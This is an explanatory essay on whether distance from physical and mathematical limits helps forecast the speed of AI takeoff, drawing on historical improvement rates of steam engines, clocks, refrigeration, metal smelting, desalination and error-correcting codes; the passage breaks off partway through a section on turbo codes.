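# How informative is distance from physical limits for forecasting AI takeoff?

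## What does distance from physical limits have to do with AI takeoff?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Forecasters disagree about how long it will last. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano instead defined takeoff as slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year.

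*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes three camps of forecasters. Some expect AI to speed up AI research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, with each stage visible to the outside world. Others expect a feedback loop that compresses years of progress into months or weeks. A third camp thinks bottlenecks could put a decade or more between AI that automates research and superintelligence, meaning ability well above the human level in virtually every field. Simulation results vary just as widely. In the *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, some runs reach superintelligence within months of automating AI research, while others stall until more computing power arrives. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites the same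 group's estimate that, at full speed, it would take 1.5 years to get from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outdoes top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

AI runs on computers, which need energy and materials, and physical laws limit what anyone can get out of either. Forecasters on both sides of the takeoff dispute use the distance from these limits to predict how fast progress will be. Some observe that today's computing is very far below the limits and conclude that AI could improve very fast. Others look at technologies that have almost reached their limits and expect growth to slow.

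### How forecasters measure AI progress

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as a multiplication. Forecasters measure the computation, or compute, used to train an AI model in FLOP, and the energy efficiency of chips in FLOP per joule (FLOP/J). A raw FLOP count doesn't reflect improvements in software. If a new training method reaches the same performance with half the arithmetic, the effect is the same as doubling the developer's compute. Forecasters therefore multiply physical compute by software efficiency and call the product effective compute.

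These quantities grow so quickly that people in the field count in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, and six OOMs are a factor of a million. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which is 0.7 OOM a year, or a tenfold rise every 17 months. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by 0.40 OOM a year, so a tenfold rise takes two and a half years. Chip performance per dollar grows by 0.17 OOM a year, so a tenfold rise takes about six years.

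*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) divides AI progress into three sources, which are software (training algorithms, data, and better ways of using a trained model), chip technology (the quality of each chip), and chip production (the number of chips made). AI could eventually do the work behind all three, and each would then form a feedback loop in which better AI produces still better AI. The loops would run at different speeds. Training a new leading model takes about three months, getting new technology into chip factories and producing a large stock of chips takes many months, and building new factories takes years. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as very fast AI progress driven by one or more of these loops. In a software intelligence explosion, progress accelerates through better software alone, with a fixed stock of chips.

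### Physical, mathematical and paradigm limits

A physical limit is the best performance that physical law allows for any design. For example, physicist Tom Murphy's *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011) puts the limit for white light at 251 lumens (a unit of visible light) per watt, which only an ideal source that emits nothing outside the visible range would reach. An incandescent bulb produces about 14 lumens per watt. Headroom is the ratio of the best performance a stated limit allows to the performance achieved today, so the bulb's headroom is about 18.

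No improvement to the incandescent bulb could have used up that headroom. The bulb shines because a current heats a wire, but a glowing wire gives off most of its energy as invisible infrared, and a wire hot enough to do much better would melt. The best performance a given design family can reach is its paradigm limit, which is usually far below the physical limit. Incandescent bulbs spent decades on a plateau, a long period in which performance hardly improves, while most of the physical headroom remained. Fluorescent tubes and then light-emitting diodes (LEDs) got past the bulb's limit by making light in other ways. Murphy (2022), in *Limits to economic growth*, puts LEDs at ten times the performance of incandescent lamps and a factor of three below the theoretical limit.

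A mathematical limit is a proven ceiling on how well a code, a compressor or an algorithm can perform. Compressing a file that is already compressed runs into such a limit, so it saves almost nothing. Recording a thousand tosses of a fair coin takes a thousand bits on average, even with a better program or a faster computer.

AI faces several ceilings at once. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that even an optimal silicon chip may fall far below the physical limits of computing, and that even an optimal neural network may fall far below the most intelligence the same compute could produce. Training data may lack what a system needs to learn certain skills, and flaws in the AI that starts a takeoff may stall it even earlier. The highest ceilings are limits on intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would still have to run experiments to find things out,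 and it could not predict some chaotic systems. An estimate of headroom therefore means little unless its author says which ceiling it refers to.

### The case for speed and the case for slowing

The argument that distance favours a fast takeoff has roughly this form:

1. The software, the chips and the chip supply behind AI all stand many OOMs below what physics allows.
2. Once AI can do the research, and later the factory work, it can climb through that room much faster than people could.
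3. Each gain helps to produce the next, so a longer climb leaves more time to accelerate.
4. Therefore AI could go very far in a short time, and the higher the limits, the higher its top speed.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill of Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, write that an intelligence explosion "will be bigger and faster if effective physical limits are further away". Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates the room for progress at about 12 orders of magnitude for software, 6 for chip technology and 5 for chip production using energy captured on Earth.

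More headroom lets progress go further, but it raises the top speed only if doublings of effective compute get shorter over time. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. With 3 OOMs of headroom there is room for ten doublings, and the last takes between four and five months. With 12 OOMs there is room for forty, and the last takes six days. If each doubling instead took 10% longer than the one before, the extra headroom would add only ever slower progress. Davidson and colleagues accept that the doublings must get shorter, and put the chance that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about one half, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation.

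They are also more cautious than the slogan suggests about whether progress will reach physical limits. Forethought warns that progress "could slow long before effective physical limits are reached", and names diminishing returns and regulation as possible causes. One scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible is a rapid burst of software progress that slows after about 3 orders of magnitude, a quarter of their estimated distance to those limits.

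Other writers use the distance more modestly, to answer the objection that physical limits will get in the way. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) mentions a calculation by the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman that Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, could continue for 600 years before reaching a physical limit. It concludes that such remote limits should have no meaningful effect on when very capable AI arrives. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) considers whether physical limits might stop AI from pushing world economic growth above 30% a year. It estimates that these limits alone would permit 10^40 FLOP a year on Earth, enough to run 10^17 virtual workers, which would be like increasing the world's population by seven orders of magnitude. The paper rates physical limits as "very unlikely" (a probability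 of 1% to 10%) to block explosive growth, but it does not extend that judgment to engineering limits. The claim that physical limits are unlikely to stop growth is well supported, but it doesn't establish what would drive growth or how fast growth would be.

The opposing argument starts from machines that have little room left:

1. No device can pass its physical limit, so one that runs at 50% efficiency can at best double its performance.
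2. Many of the machines on which the economy depends already run close to their limits.
3. Past growth came partly from making such machines better, and engineers cannot repeat those gains.
4. Therefore growth should slow, and an explosion is unlikely.

In *Can Economic Growth Last?*, Murphy estimates that society as a whole can improve its energy efficiency by only about a factor of two. Electric motors, pumps, battery charging and power transmission often work at around 90% efficiency. About two-thirds of American energy goes through heat engines, which include car engines and most power stations, and Murphy judges that these cannot improve by much more than a factor of two. Efficiency has improved by roughly 1% a year, which doubles it in 70 years, so the gains would run out this century. Murphy allows that the true factor might be three or four, which would delay the end of the gains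 but not prevent it. In the 2022 article, Murphy expects "much less than an order of magnitude of improvement" in most applications, at a rate that starts below 1% a year and declines.

Murphy writes about economic growth in general. Magnus Vinding's *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* uses the same facts to argue against the forecast that growth will accelerate by orders of magnitude: "Many of our technologies thus cannot be made orders of magnitude more efficient". Vinding also cites slowing scientific progress, economists' growth forecasts, and the approaching end of Moore's law. The end of Moore's law is a paradigm limit, and Vinding grants that some other kind of hardware might replace today's silicon.

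One of Vinding's supporting observations has not held up. In 2021, Vinding noted that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had apparently stopped growing after 2018. Epoch AI finds that it has since risen about 10,000-fold among the top models, because developers installed more chips, trained for longer and bought better processors. Total compute grew even though one component was near its ceiling, because developers could use more of that component.

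The two arguments make compatible claims about distance from physical limits, since an electric motor can be at 90% of its limit while a computer chip is at a millionth of its own. Murphy's ceilings matter for AI only if machines near their limits hold back machines far from theirs, and a ceiling on efficiency does this only weakly. A chip factory whose pumps cannot improve can still buy more pumps, as long as it can get the energy to run them. The two sides disagree about whether energy, factories and research can expand quickly enough, which we can't determine from how far a motor or a chip is from its limit.

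### Four forecasts that distance might support

A forecaster could use distance from a limit to estimate how far a technology will eventually get, how fast it is improving now, when it will slow down, or how long improvement will take in total. People often confuse these questions. Two hypothetical technologies, a kiln and a sensor, show that answering one doesn't necessarily answer the others. Both start with three orders of magnitude of headroom, and each improves at a steady rate.

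| | Kiln | Sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Headroom at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Improvement per year | 2% | 60% |
| Total gain after ten years | 1.2-fold | 110-fold |
| Headroom after ten years | 820 | 9 |
| Years from start to ceiling | 349 | 15 |

The two technologies start with equal headroom, but one improves thirty times as fast as the other. Ten years later, the faster one is still improving by 60% a year but has far less headroom, so a forecaster who then bet on the technology with more headroom would pick the kiln, which is the slower one. Headroom might still go with faster progress on average across many technologies, but its definition doesn't guarantee this, so showing it would take evidence about how technologies behave.

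A physical limit bears most directly on forecasts of the final level, and even there it gives only an upper bound. Suppose the sensor depends on a material that can't support more than a thirtyfold gain. Progress then stalls in the eighth year with a headroom of 33, and knowing the physical limit would not have helped the sensor's makers predict where it would end up.

When growth starts to slow depends on the shape of the curve. Ord uses the standard logistic equation, in which a quantity A grows at the rate kA − kA²/K, where K is the ceiling and k the initial growth rate. The proportional growth rate is therefore k(1 − A/K), which is 99% of its initial value at a hundredth of the ceiling, 90% at a tenth, and 50% at half. If technologies followed this curve, almost all of the slowdown would come within the last order of magnitude, and distance from the ceiling would be an excellent guide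 to its timing. Ord also describes a drag from the system's growing size or complexity, which could stop growth well before the system is optimal. If every round of AI improvement needs some minimum time, the growth rate could also level off, leaving steady exponential growth while ability is still far from its limit.

The time it takes to reach a limit depends on both the distance to it and the rate of growth. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) gives this time as t = k/r, where r is the yearly growth rate and k, in the simplest case, is the natural logarithm of the headroom. The paper cites a 1964 calculation by the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who found that energy use growing at 1% a year would match the entire output of the Sun in 3,200 years. Nachtrieb and Smith think AI could push the growth of electricity use to 15% a year, at which rate covering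 the same distance would take a little over 200 years. Because the time depends on the logarithm of the headroom, it is not very sensitive to where the limit lies. Raising a limit a thousandfold would add only about four years for a quantity that grows as fast as training compute does today, while halving the growth rate would double the total time.

Forecasters define the end of takeoff by comparing AI's abilities with people's. The AI Futures Project counts an AI as superintelligent when its lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. If that level is below what physical limits allow, the length of takeoff depends on how fast AI improves up to that level. The remaining distance to the limits could be 2 or 20 orders of magnitude without changing the length of takeoff, unless the limits also affect how fast AI improves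 before then.

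## Did engines, clocks and smelters slow down near their limits?

On the logistic curve Ord uses, a technology improves at nearly full speed until it is within about a factor of ten of its ceiling, and then slows sharply. Few technologies have both a well-understood ceiling and records long enough to test this pattern. Steam engines have both, although their ceiling has moved over time.

### The Carnot limit

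A heat engine takes heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and releases the rest to something cold. In a steam power plant the heat comes from a boiler, and the rest goes to a condenser, where the used steam turns back into water. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot showed that the best possible efficiency depends only on the temperatures of the hot and cold parts. In its modern form, the Carnot limit is

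maximum efficiency = 1 − Tcold/Thot

with both temperatures in kelvin, which is degrees Celsius plus 273.

The limit follows from the second law of thermodynamics, under which total entropy (roughly, disorder) never falls. When a boiler at temperature Thot gives up heat Q, its entropy falls by Q/Thot. The engine must raise the condenser's entropy by at least as much, so it has to release at least Q × Tcold/Thot of heat into the condenser, where Tcold is the condenser's temperature. Only the remaining heat can become work. Better pistons or turbine blades can't raise this limit, and an engine that reached it would have to run infinitely slowly.

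With a condenser at 40 °C, a steam engine can turn at most 16% of its heat into work if the steam is at 100 °C, 34% at 200 °C and 64% at 600 °C. The same formula gives all three limits, but engineers can use hotter steam only if they have metals that stay strong at that temperature. A ceiling calculated for steam at 200 °C is therefore a paradigm limit, even though it comes from a law of physics. An engine that turns 14% of its heat into work has a headroom of 2.4 against the 200 °C ceiling and 4.5 against the 600 °C ceiling.

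### Steam engines

Lienhard (1979), in *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s*, measured how fast fourteen technologies had improved, in one case over five centuries. For each one Lienhard, a mechanical engineer, chose a measure that technologists had strong reasons to raise, such as the efficiency of an engine. Size for its own sake, such as the height of buildings, did not count. Lienhard then fitted the curve

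Q = Q0 × n^((t − t0)/30)

where Q is the quality of the technology in year t, Q0 is its quality in a starting year t0, and n is the factor by which it improves in thirty years, roughly an engineer's working life. This curve has no ceiling. Lienhard handled limits separately, by calling a technology "complete" once further inventions could no longer keep improving it. If a new device changed the technology's basic character, as electrical timekeeping did for the mechanical clock, Lienhard counted it as a replacement and ended the series.

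The first steam engines in the series turned 0.63% of the energy in their coal into useful work. Thomas Newcomen's design dominated the series until the 1770s. By 1843 the best engine converted 14.2%. A trend line rising 3.1% a year, or 2.5-fold every thirty years, fits the whole period. The last column below extends that line.

| Year | Engine | Efficiency | Trend line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1775 | Newcomen engine, redesigned by John Smeaton | 1.1% | 1.6% |
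| 1784 | James Watt's double-acting engine, with steam cutoff | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| 1819 | Best engines of Watt's lifetime | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| 1843 | Ernst Alban's engine | 14.2% | 12.5% |
| 1902 | Triple-expansion engine with a binary cycle | 26.8% | 75% |

The trend had to break, because it would have passed 100% in about 1911. According to Lienhard, the curve began to flatten after about 1850. Between 1843 and 1902 efficiency rose by only 1.1% a year, about a third of the earlier rate.

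The timing of the slowdown fits a logistic curve better with the 34% ceiling that the era's materials allowed than with the 64% ceiling that later alloys made possible. If efficiency had grown logistically, with the earlier 3.1% as its initial growth rate, the climb from 14.2% to 26.8% would have taken 54 years under the lower ceiling and 30 under the higher one. It actually took 59. This comparison isn't conclusive, because it rests on two data points and 200 °C is only a round figure for the steam of the period. Someone in 1843 who knew only the higher ceiling would have expected fast progress to last longer than it did.

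Lienhard attributed the flattening to both materials and the second law of thermodynamics, and concluded that ingenuity could never again significantly raise the efficiency of steam plants.

### Mechanical clocks

Clocks had far more room to improve than steam engines did. Medieval mechanical clocks gained or lost between fifteen minutes and an hour a day. Around 1580 the astronomer Tycho Brahe reported an error of about 30 seconds, and in 1904 the best clock at the US Naval Observatory was off by 0.015 seconds a day. Lienhard measured accuracy as the number of days a clock runs before it is off by one second. By that measure, clocks improved by a factor of 1.95 every thirty years, or 2.3% a year, for about five centuries.

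No law of physics required clocks to improve so slowly. The best atomic clocks now keep time to about one part in 10^18, eleven orders of magnitude better than the Naval Observatory's clock. A medieval clock that lost half an hour a day therefore had a headroom of at least 10^16. The steam engine improved faster, even though a Newcomen engine had a headroom of only about 100 measured against the 64% ceiling.

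Progress in clocks also stalled for long stretches while they were still very far from any physical limit. The most accurate eighteenth-century clock in Lienhard's data, from 1758, was off by 0.102 seconds a day. The next clock in the series, at the Greenwich Observatory in 1850, was off by 0.149 seconds a day. The series shows no gain in almost a century, though it has so few clocks that it may have missed better ones.

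Lienhard attributed steady growth to technologists and their customers, who get used to a certain percentage improvement per generation and neither demand nor absorb more. If he is right, distance from a limit doesn't affect the rate of improvement until the limit constrains further improvement. The speed of travel on land also grew steadily, rising 1.86-fold every thirty years from 1803 to 1965, and the trend did not change when aircraft became faster than trains and cars.

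The rates differed greatly between technologies, and Lienhard linked them to when each technology began. Technologies that began before the 1830s roughly doubled in quality every thirty years, and later ones improved faster the later they started. Computers, which Lienhard followed from 1945 to 1970, improved by a factor of 10^12 per thirty years, or about 150% a year. Extrapolating the pattern, Lienhard calculated that devices invented in the late 1970s should improve about five-million-fold every decade. Lienhard concluded that technology had begun to speed up its own development. The evidence for that is weaker than the fitted curves suggest, because the late starters in the sample are mostly electronic devices, and a short record from a technology's best years can't show whether its growth will last.

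### How the choice of measure hides or reveals a limit

Low temperatures are an odd case in Lienhard's study because the data show no slowdown, even though nothing can be colder than absolute zero (0 K). Refrigeration reached 233 K in 1860 and 4.2 K in 1908, and in the 1930s physicists got within a few thousandths of a degree of zero. Lienhard found a 21.5-fold improvement every thirty years, or about 11% a year.

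This is because Lienhard measured coldness as 1/T, the inverse of the absolute temperature, minus its value at room temperature (298 K). As T approaches zero, 1/T grows without bound. An equally natural measure, the number of kelvins below room temperature, can never exceed 298, so the same records look very different on that scale.

| Year | Lowest temperature | Degrees below room temperature | Share of the possible 298 | Lienhard's coldness |
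|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1860 | 233.2 K | 65 | 22% | 0.0009 |
| 1877 | 82 K | 216 | 72% | 0.0088 |
| 1898 | 20.3 K | 278 | 93% | 0.046 |
| 1908 | 4.2 K | 294 | 98.6% | 0.23 |
| 1932 | 0.7 K | 297 | 99.8% | 1.4 |

Measured in degrees, cooling had nearly reached its limit by 1908, and the next 24 years added about 1%, but those same years brought a sixfold gain on Lienhard's scale.

Lienhard's measure of coldness has a physical justification. A refrigerator is a heat engine in reverse, so the Carnot argument applies to it too. Removing one joule of heat at temperature T and releasing it into a room at 298 K takes at least 298/T − 1 joules of work, which is 298 times Lienhard's coldness. That minimum is about 70 joules at 4.2 K and 425 joules at 0.7 K. The last few degrees were therefore much harder to gain than the first two hundred. They were of no use for cooling a warehouse, but they were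 the ones that mattered to physicists, who discovered superconductivity (the loss of all electrical resistance) near 4 K.

The same choice arises with any efficiency. Raising a motor from 90% to 99% improves its efficiency by a tenth but cuts its losses tenfold. The 90% motor's headroom is therefore about 1.1-fold if measured by efficiency and unlimited if measured by losses. AI researchers also face this choice when they report either the share of test questions a model gets right, which cannot exceed 100%, or how rarely it makes a mistake.

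Engines can keep getting lighter and cheaper after their efficiency levels off, so whether they seem to slow down near a limit depends on the measure. Koh and Magee (2008), in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, tracked energy technologies over more than a century, using measures such as an engine's power per kilogram, per litre or per dollar, and the energy a battery stores per kilogram. They found exponential growth of 3% to 13% a year with no clear sign of saturation, even as new kinds of battery replaced old ones. Unlike efficiency, these measures have no maximum of 100%, although physics does eventually limit what a kilogram of material can do.

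The answer also depends on what counts as a single technology. In Lienhard's figures, some of which come from an earlier study, incandescent light gains 6.4-fold in lumens per watt every thirty years between 1880 and 1960, or about 140-fold over the whole period. A bulb that reached 14 lumens per watt would have had to start at 0.1, which is about what a candle gives and well below Thomas Edison's first lamps. The underlying curve therefore probably combines several kinds of light source, which hides the filament bulb's plateau.

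### Iron, aluminium and steel

Heavy industry usually measures efficiency by energy used per tonne, and thermodynamics sets the minimum energy needed to separate a metal from its ore. *The energy required to produce materials* (Gutowski, Sahni and colleagues, 2013) compiles records for two centuries of making pig iron, the crude iron from a blast furnace, and one century of aluminium smelting. Efficiency improved by 1.0% to 1.5% a year. At that pace, the energy needed for a tonne of metal halves every 46 to 69 years.

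The main steps in making these metals are now about 60% efficient relative to the thermodynamic minimum, which leaves a headroom of 1.7. Extrapolating backwards at the historical rates of improvement suggests that pig iron had a headroom of between 12 and 33 two centuries ago. Ironmakers therefore had room for at least a tenfold improvement, but they still improved more slowly than clockmakers.

If the same rates continued, smelters would reach the minimum in 34 to 51 years. Gutowski and colleagues note that progress slows as a process nears its limit, so it should take longer. The team also examined whether manufacturers of steel, cement, paper, plastics and aluminium could cut the energy they use per tonne by 75%. MIT News reported that installing the best available technology in every plant, whatever the cost, would achieve less than half of that cut. Even the most aggressive scenario,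 which also included more recycling, cut energy use by only about 50%, or a factor of two. Murphy estimates the same factor for the economy as a whole.

Aluminium smelting has continued to improve since then. *Ground breaking technology*, by the Norwegian producer Hydro, gives a world average of 14.1 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity per kilogram, against 12.3 for the new cells at Hydro's Karmøy pilot plant. Hydro later reported that a 75-day test of twenty of these cells in late 2020 confirmed the lower figure. It expected a few experimental cells to use 11.5 to 11.8. The gap between the average smelter and the pilot plant equals roughly 9 to 14 years of progress at the historical rate. Even if the best cells stopped improving, the industry's average efficiency could keep rising for years as companies replaced old equipment.

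Estimates of headroom also depend on how much of the production process they include. *Bandwidth Study on Energy Use and Potential Energy Saving Opportunities*, by Jamison, Kramer and colleagues for the US Department of Energy, covers American iron and steel plants. Its figures imply that in 2010 the sector used about 2.6 times its thermodynamic minimum energy. This is well above the 1.7 for the main steps, partly because it includes steps such as rolling and partly because the recession left plants running below capacity. The study estimates that the best existing equipment would bring the ratio down to about 2.0, and that technologies still under development could bring it to 1.6. It labels the rest of the gap "impractical".

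### Desalination

Seawater desalination shows a slowdown near a limit more clearly, because the limit is precise and the technology has come very close to it. In reverse osmosis, the most efficient method in large-scale use, pumps push seawater against a membrane that lets water through and holds back salt. The pressure must exceed the seawater's osmotic pressure, which is the pressure needed to stop fresh water from flowing back towards the salt. As fresh water passes through the membrane, the remaining brine gets saltier and its osmotic pressure rises.

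*The Future of Seawater Desalination* (Elimelech and Phillip, 2011) calculates that turning half of a given volume of typical seawater into fresh water takes at least 1.06 kWh per cubic metre of fresh water, whatever the method. To reach that minimum, a reverse-osmosis plant would have to raise the pressure continuously as the brine got saltier. Real plants usually apply a single pressure, which has to be high enough for the saltiest brine at the end. Even with perfect pumps and no friction, such a plant would need 1.56 kWh. This higher figure is a paradigm limit, and plants can get below it by raising the pressure in several stages.

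The separation step in desalination used 15 kWh per cubic metre in the early 1970s, according to *Towards Electrochemical Water Desalination Techniques* (Folaranmi, Bechelany and colleagues, 2020). By 2011, well-designed systems needed about 2 kWh, according to Elimelech and Phillip. Energy use therefore fell by about 5% a year for four decades, from 14 times the minimum of 1.06 kWh to 1.9 times. Engineers achieved this with more permeable membranes, better pumps, and devices that recover energy from the pressurised brine.

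By then one of those sources of progress had largely run out. Membranes once needed a pressure far above the osmotic pressure to let water through at a useful rate, but in modern plants the excess is only 10% to 20%. A more permeable membrane can only reduce that excess. Elimelech and Phillip discuss carbon nanotubes, through which water had flowed a thousand to ten thousand times faster than conventional theory predicts. Membranes made from them could be four to six times as permeable as existing ones. A plant might then need less membrane, which would lower its cost, but it would save very little energy.

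Progress since 2011 has been slower. Guinness World Records' *Lowest energy consumption for a reverse osmosis water separation step* lists 1.7 kWh, which the Saudi Water Authority achieved at Shoaibah in April 2025. TradeArabia's *Saudi Water Authority sets new Guinness record at Yanbu plant* (2026) reports that the authority announced 1.55 kWh at a plant in Yanbu a year later. Going from 2 to 1.55 kWh in fifteen years is an improvement of 1.7% a year, a third of the earlier pace, and it leaves a headroom of about 1.5. The record is slightly below the 1.56 kWh of an ideal single-pressure plant, which is possible because that figure assumes half the seawater becomes fresh water. A plant that converted only 40% would produce less salty brine and could in principle use about 1.3 kWh.

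Whole plants are further from the limit, because they also have to pump in the seawater, clean it before it reaches the membrane, and treat the product. Daleel's *Saudi water innovation sets new Guinness World Records* reports that these steps brought the total at Shoaibah to 2.34 kWh. Four years earlier, Arab News' *Saudi water desalination corporation sets Guinness World Record* (2021) reported a total of 2.27 kWh for another Saudi plant. Ordinary plants use more, at three to four times the theoretical minimum. Elimelech and Phillip gave 3 to 4 kWh for the most modern plants in 2011, and Folaranmi and colleagues gave 3.5 to 4.5 kWh in 2020. The two reviews may not cover the same mix of plants, but their figures don't show typical plants improving over those nine years.

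Closing much of that remaining gap does not require new science. *Batch design cuts excess energy consumption in reverse osmosis desalination by 82%* (Davis) describes a 2024 study of 39 plants, which found that state-of-the-art methods could remove 69% of the energy used beyond the thermodynamic minimum. Future designs could remove 82%. Efficiency gains at the typical plant seem to have slowed well short of the limit, although gains in the separation step slowed near it.

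### Headroom and speed compared

The table below shows the series together. For steam it uses the 64% ceiling, and for clocks it uses today's best atomic clocks in place of a known limit.

| Technology | Period | Headroom at the start | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical clocks | 1400–1920 | at least 10^16 | 2.3% |
| Steam engines | 1742–1843 | about 110 | 3.1% |
| Steam engines | 1843–1902 | 4.5 | 1.1% |
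| Pig iron | past two centuries | 12–33 | 1.0–1.5% |
| Desalination, separation step | early 1970s–2011 | 14 | 5% |
| Desalination, separation step | 2011–2026 | 1.9 | 1.7% |

Steam engines and desalination, the two technologies that appear twice in the table, both slowed to about a third of their earlier pace as they neared their limits. Steam engines were within a factor of five of their limit when they slowed, and desalination was within a factor of two. This broadly supports the logistic curve's prediction that the slowdown comes in the last order of magnitude. Comparing different technologies shows no such link between distance from the limit and speed of improvement. Clocks started at least fourteen orders of magnitude further from their limit than steam engines did, yet improved more slowly. Desalination started closer to its limit than any other technology in the table except perhaps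 pig iron, yet improved fastest.

Progress doesn't always slow down before it reaches a ceiling, either. Lienhard found that the greatest depth people had reached in the ocean grew 3.46-fold every thirty years, or 4.2% a year, until 1960, when Jacques Piccard and Don Walsh took the submersible *Trieste* to the deepest known point of the ocean floor. The series ended there because there was nowhere deeper to go. This limit was set by geography, but the case helps to explain why engines behave differently. Water pressure rises steadily with depth, so the last kilometre adds no more pressure than the one before it, and depth records can keep growing at the same rate until they reach the bottom. Heat engines and desalination plants improve by reducing losses, and once most of the losses are gone, even a large cut in what remains adds little to performance.

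Small headroom therefore gives a forecaster good reason to expect slower progress on that measure, provided that getting closer to the limit means removing the last losses. Large headroom is compatible with a very wide range of rates. The clocks Lienhard studied improved by about 2% a year and the computers by about 150%, though both were many orders of magnitude from their physical limits.

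## What happened where mathematics set the ceiling?

Engine builders approach the Carnot limit by finding stronger metals and reducing friction. The limits on codes and algorithms are mathematical, and one new idea can close much of the remaining gap at once. Records for error-correcting codes and matrix multiplication both go back more than fifty years. Engineers knew the limit on codes from the start, but the limit on matrix multiplication became known only in November 2026, and it wasn't where most computer scientists had expected.

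### Shannon's limit on communication

A radio signal picks up noise on its way, so the receiver mistakes some ones for zeros. Engineers once thought they could prevent such errors only by transmitting with more power or by repeating the message. In 1948 Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories showed that a sender could instead add redundant bits, from which the receiver works out which bits are wrong. With a good enough code, errors become as rare as anyone likes, provided that the data rate stays below the channel's capacity. Guizzo (2004), in *Closing in on the Perfect Code*, gives Shannon's formula for it:

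C = W log2(1 + P/N)

Here C is the capacity in bits per second, W is the bandwidth in hertz, P is the signal power and N is the noise power. A channel one megahertz wide can carry a million bits per second if the signal and noise are equally strong, and two million if the signal is three times as strong as the noise. At rates above capacity, no code can keep errors rare, however much computing the receiver does.

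A code's headroom is the ratio of the power it needs to the least power that would allow the same data rate. Engineers state this gap in decibels (dB), which are ten times the ratio's base-10 logarithm. A code with a gap of 3.5 dB needs 10^0.35, or 2.24, times the minimum power, and one with a gap of 0.5 dB needs 1.12 times the minimum.

Shannon also proved that codes can come arbitrarily close to capacity, by showing that long codes chosen at random are nearly always good. The proof didn't provide a practical way to decode them. The receiver has to find the codeword that best matches a noisy signal, and a 1,000-bit message has 2^1000, or about 10^301, possible codewords. Decoding remained the obstacle for decades. *A proof that Reed-Muller codes achieve Shannon capacity on symmetric channels* (Abbe and Sandon, 2023) showed that a family of codes from 1954 can reach capacity on a broad class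 of channels. Engineers therefore had good enough codes six years after Shannon's theorem, but no practical way to decode them well enough to reach capacity.

### Fifty years of codes

*Channel Coding* (Costello and Forney, 2006) traces how engineers closed the gap on channels with steady random noise, such as radio links to space probes.

| Year | Code | Gap to capacity | Power needed, relative to the minimum |
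|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | None | 7.8 dB | 6.0 |
| 1977 | NASA standard for deep space | 2.5 dB | 1.8 |
| 1993 | Turbo code | 0.7 dB | 1.17 |
| 2001 | Low-density parity-check code, simulated | 0.04 dB | 1.009 |
| 2001 | Low-density parity-check code, in theory | 0.0045 dB | 1.001 |

Guizzo puts the gap before 1993 at about 3.5 dB, larger than the table's 2.5 dB. The gap varies with the code and the test conditions.

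In 1971, some specialists thought coding theory was finished. At a workshop in Florida that April, Ned Weldon gave what became known as the "coding is dead" talk. Costello and Forney think Weldon was in effect right about algebraic codes, which then dominated research. These codes guarantee the correction of a fixed number of errors, and they had reached diminishing returns. That was a paradigm limit, and Shannon's theorem implied that better codes existed. Distance from the Shannon limit was a better guide here than the experts' mood. Coding later became standard in space probes, compact discs and telephone modems. Another participant, Irwin Jacobs, answered Weldon by holding up an integrated circuit and calling it the future of coding. Over the next 35 years, chips became about a million times faster, which let engineers use decoding methods that had been far too slow in 1971.

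The distance from the limit was no guide to when better codes would be found. NASA's standard combined two codes, one that corrected most errors and another that corrected the bursts of errors left by the first. In the late 1980s, two researchers independently found that feeding parts of the decoded message back into the decoder could gain about another 1 dB. NASA used this method to rescue the Galileo mission after the probe's main antenna failed to open. Still, the best codes known in 1992 were more than 1.5 dB from the limit.

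### Turbo codes

In 1993 two French engineers, Claude Berrou and Alain Glavieux, announced turbo codes and reported a gap of 0.5 dB to the Shannon limit. Many experts assumed they had made a mistake, but other laboratories confirmed the result within a year. Costello and Forney put the gap at 0.7 dB, or 0.5 dB from the limit for codes that use only two signal levels. The new code needed about 30% less power than the NASA standard, for about the same amount of decoding work.

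A turbo encoder calculates two sets of check bits from the same data, one from the data in their original order and the other after shuffling them. The receiver has a decoder for each set. The receiver first gives every bit a score for how likely it is to be a one or a zero, say from −7 for an almost certain zero to +7 for an almost certain one. The first decoder uses its check bits to revise the scores and passes its changes to the second, which does the same with the other set and passes its changes back. After four to ten rounds, the two decoders' results usually agree.

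Berrou compared this to two people solving a crossword, one with the clues for the rows and the other with the clues for the columns. A single decoder with all the clues would be more accurate, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of clues. Each decoder must also pass on only new information, or the pair would count the same evidence twice. In an interview with MIT News, Forney compared such double counting to believing a rumour because the same people keep repeating it.

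Specialists already had most of these ingredients, but Berrou was a professor of circuit design who came to the problem when Glavieux suggested building a certain decoder as a chip. Berrou had read that such a decoder acts as a kind of signal amplifier. Electronics engineers routinely feed an amplifier's output back to its input, so he tried the same with the decoder. The coding theorist Robert McEliece told Science News that the field had concentrated on the best possible decoding, which was too slow to use, while Berrou and Glavieux settled for decoding that was good enough. They worked largely by trial and error and could not formally explain why their codes did so well.

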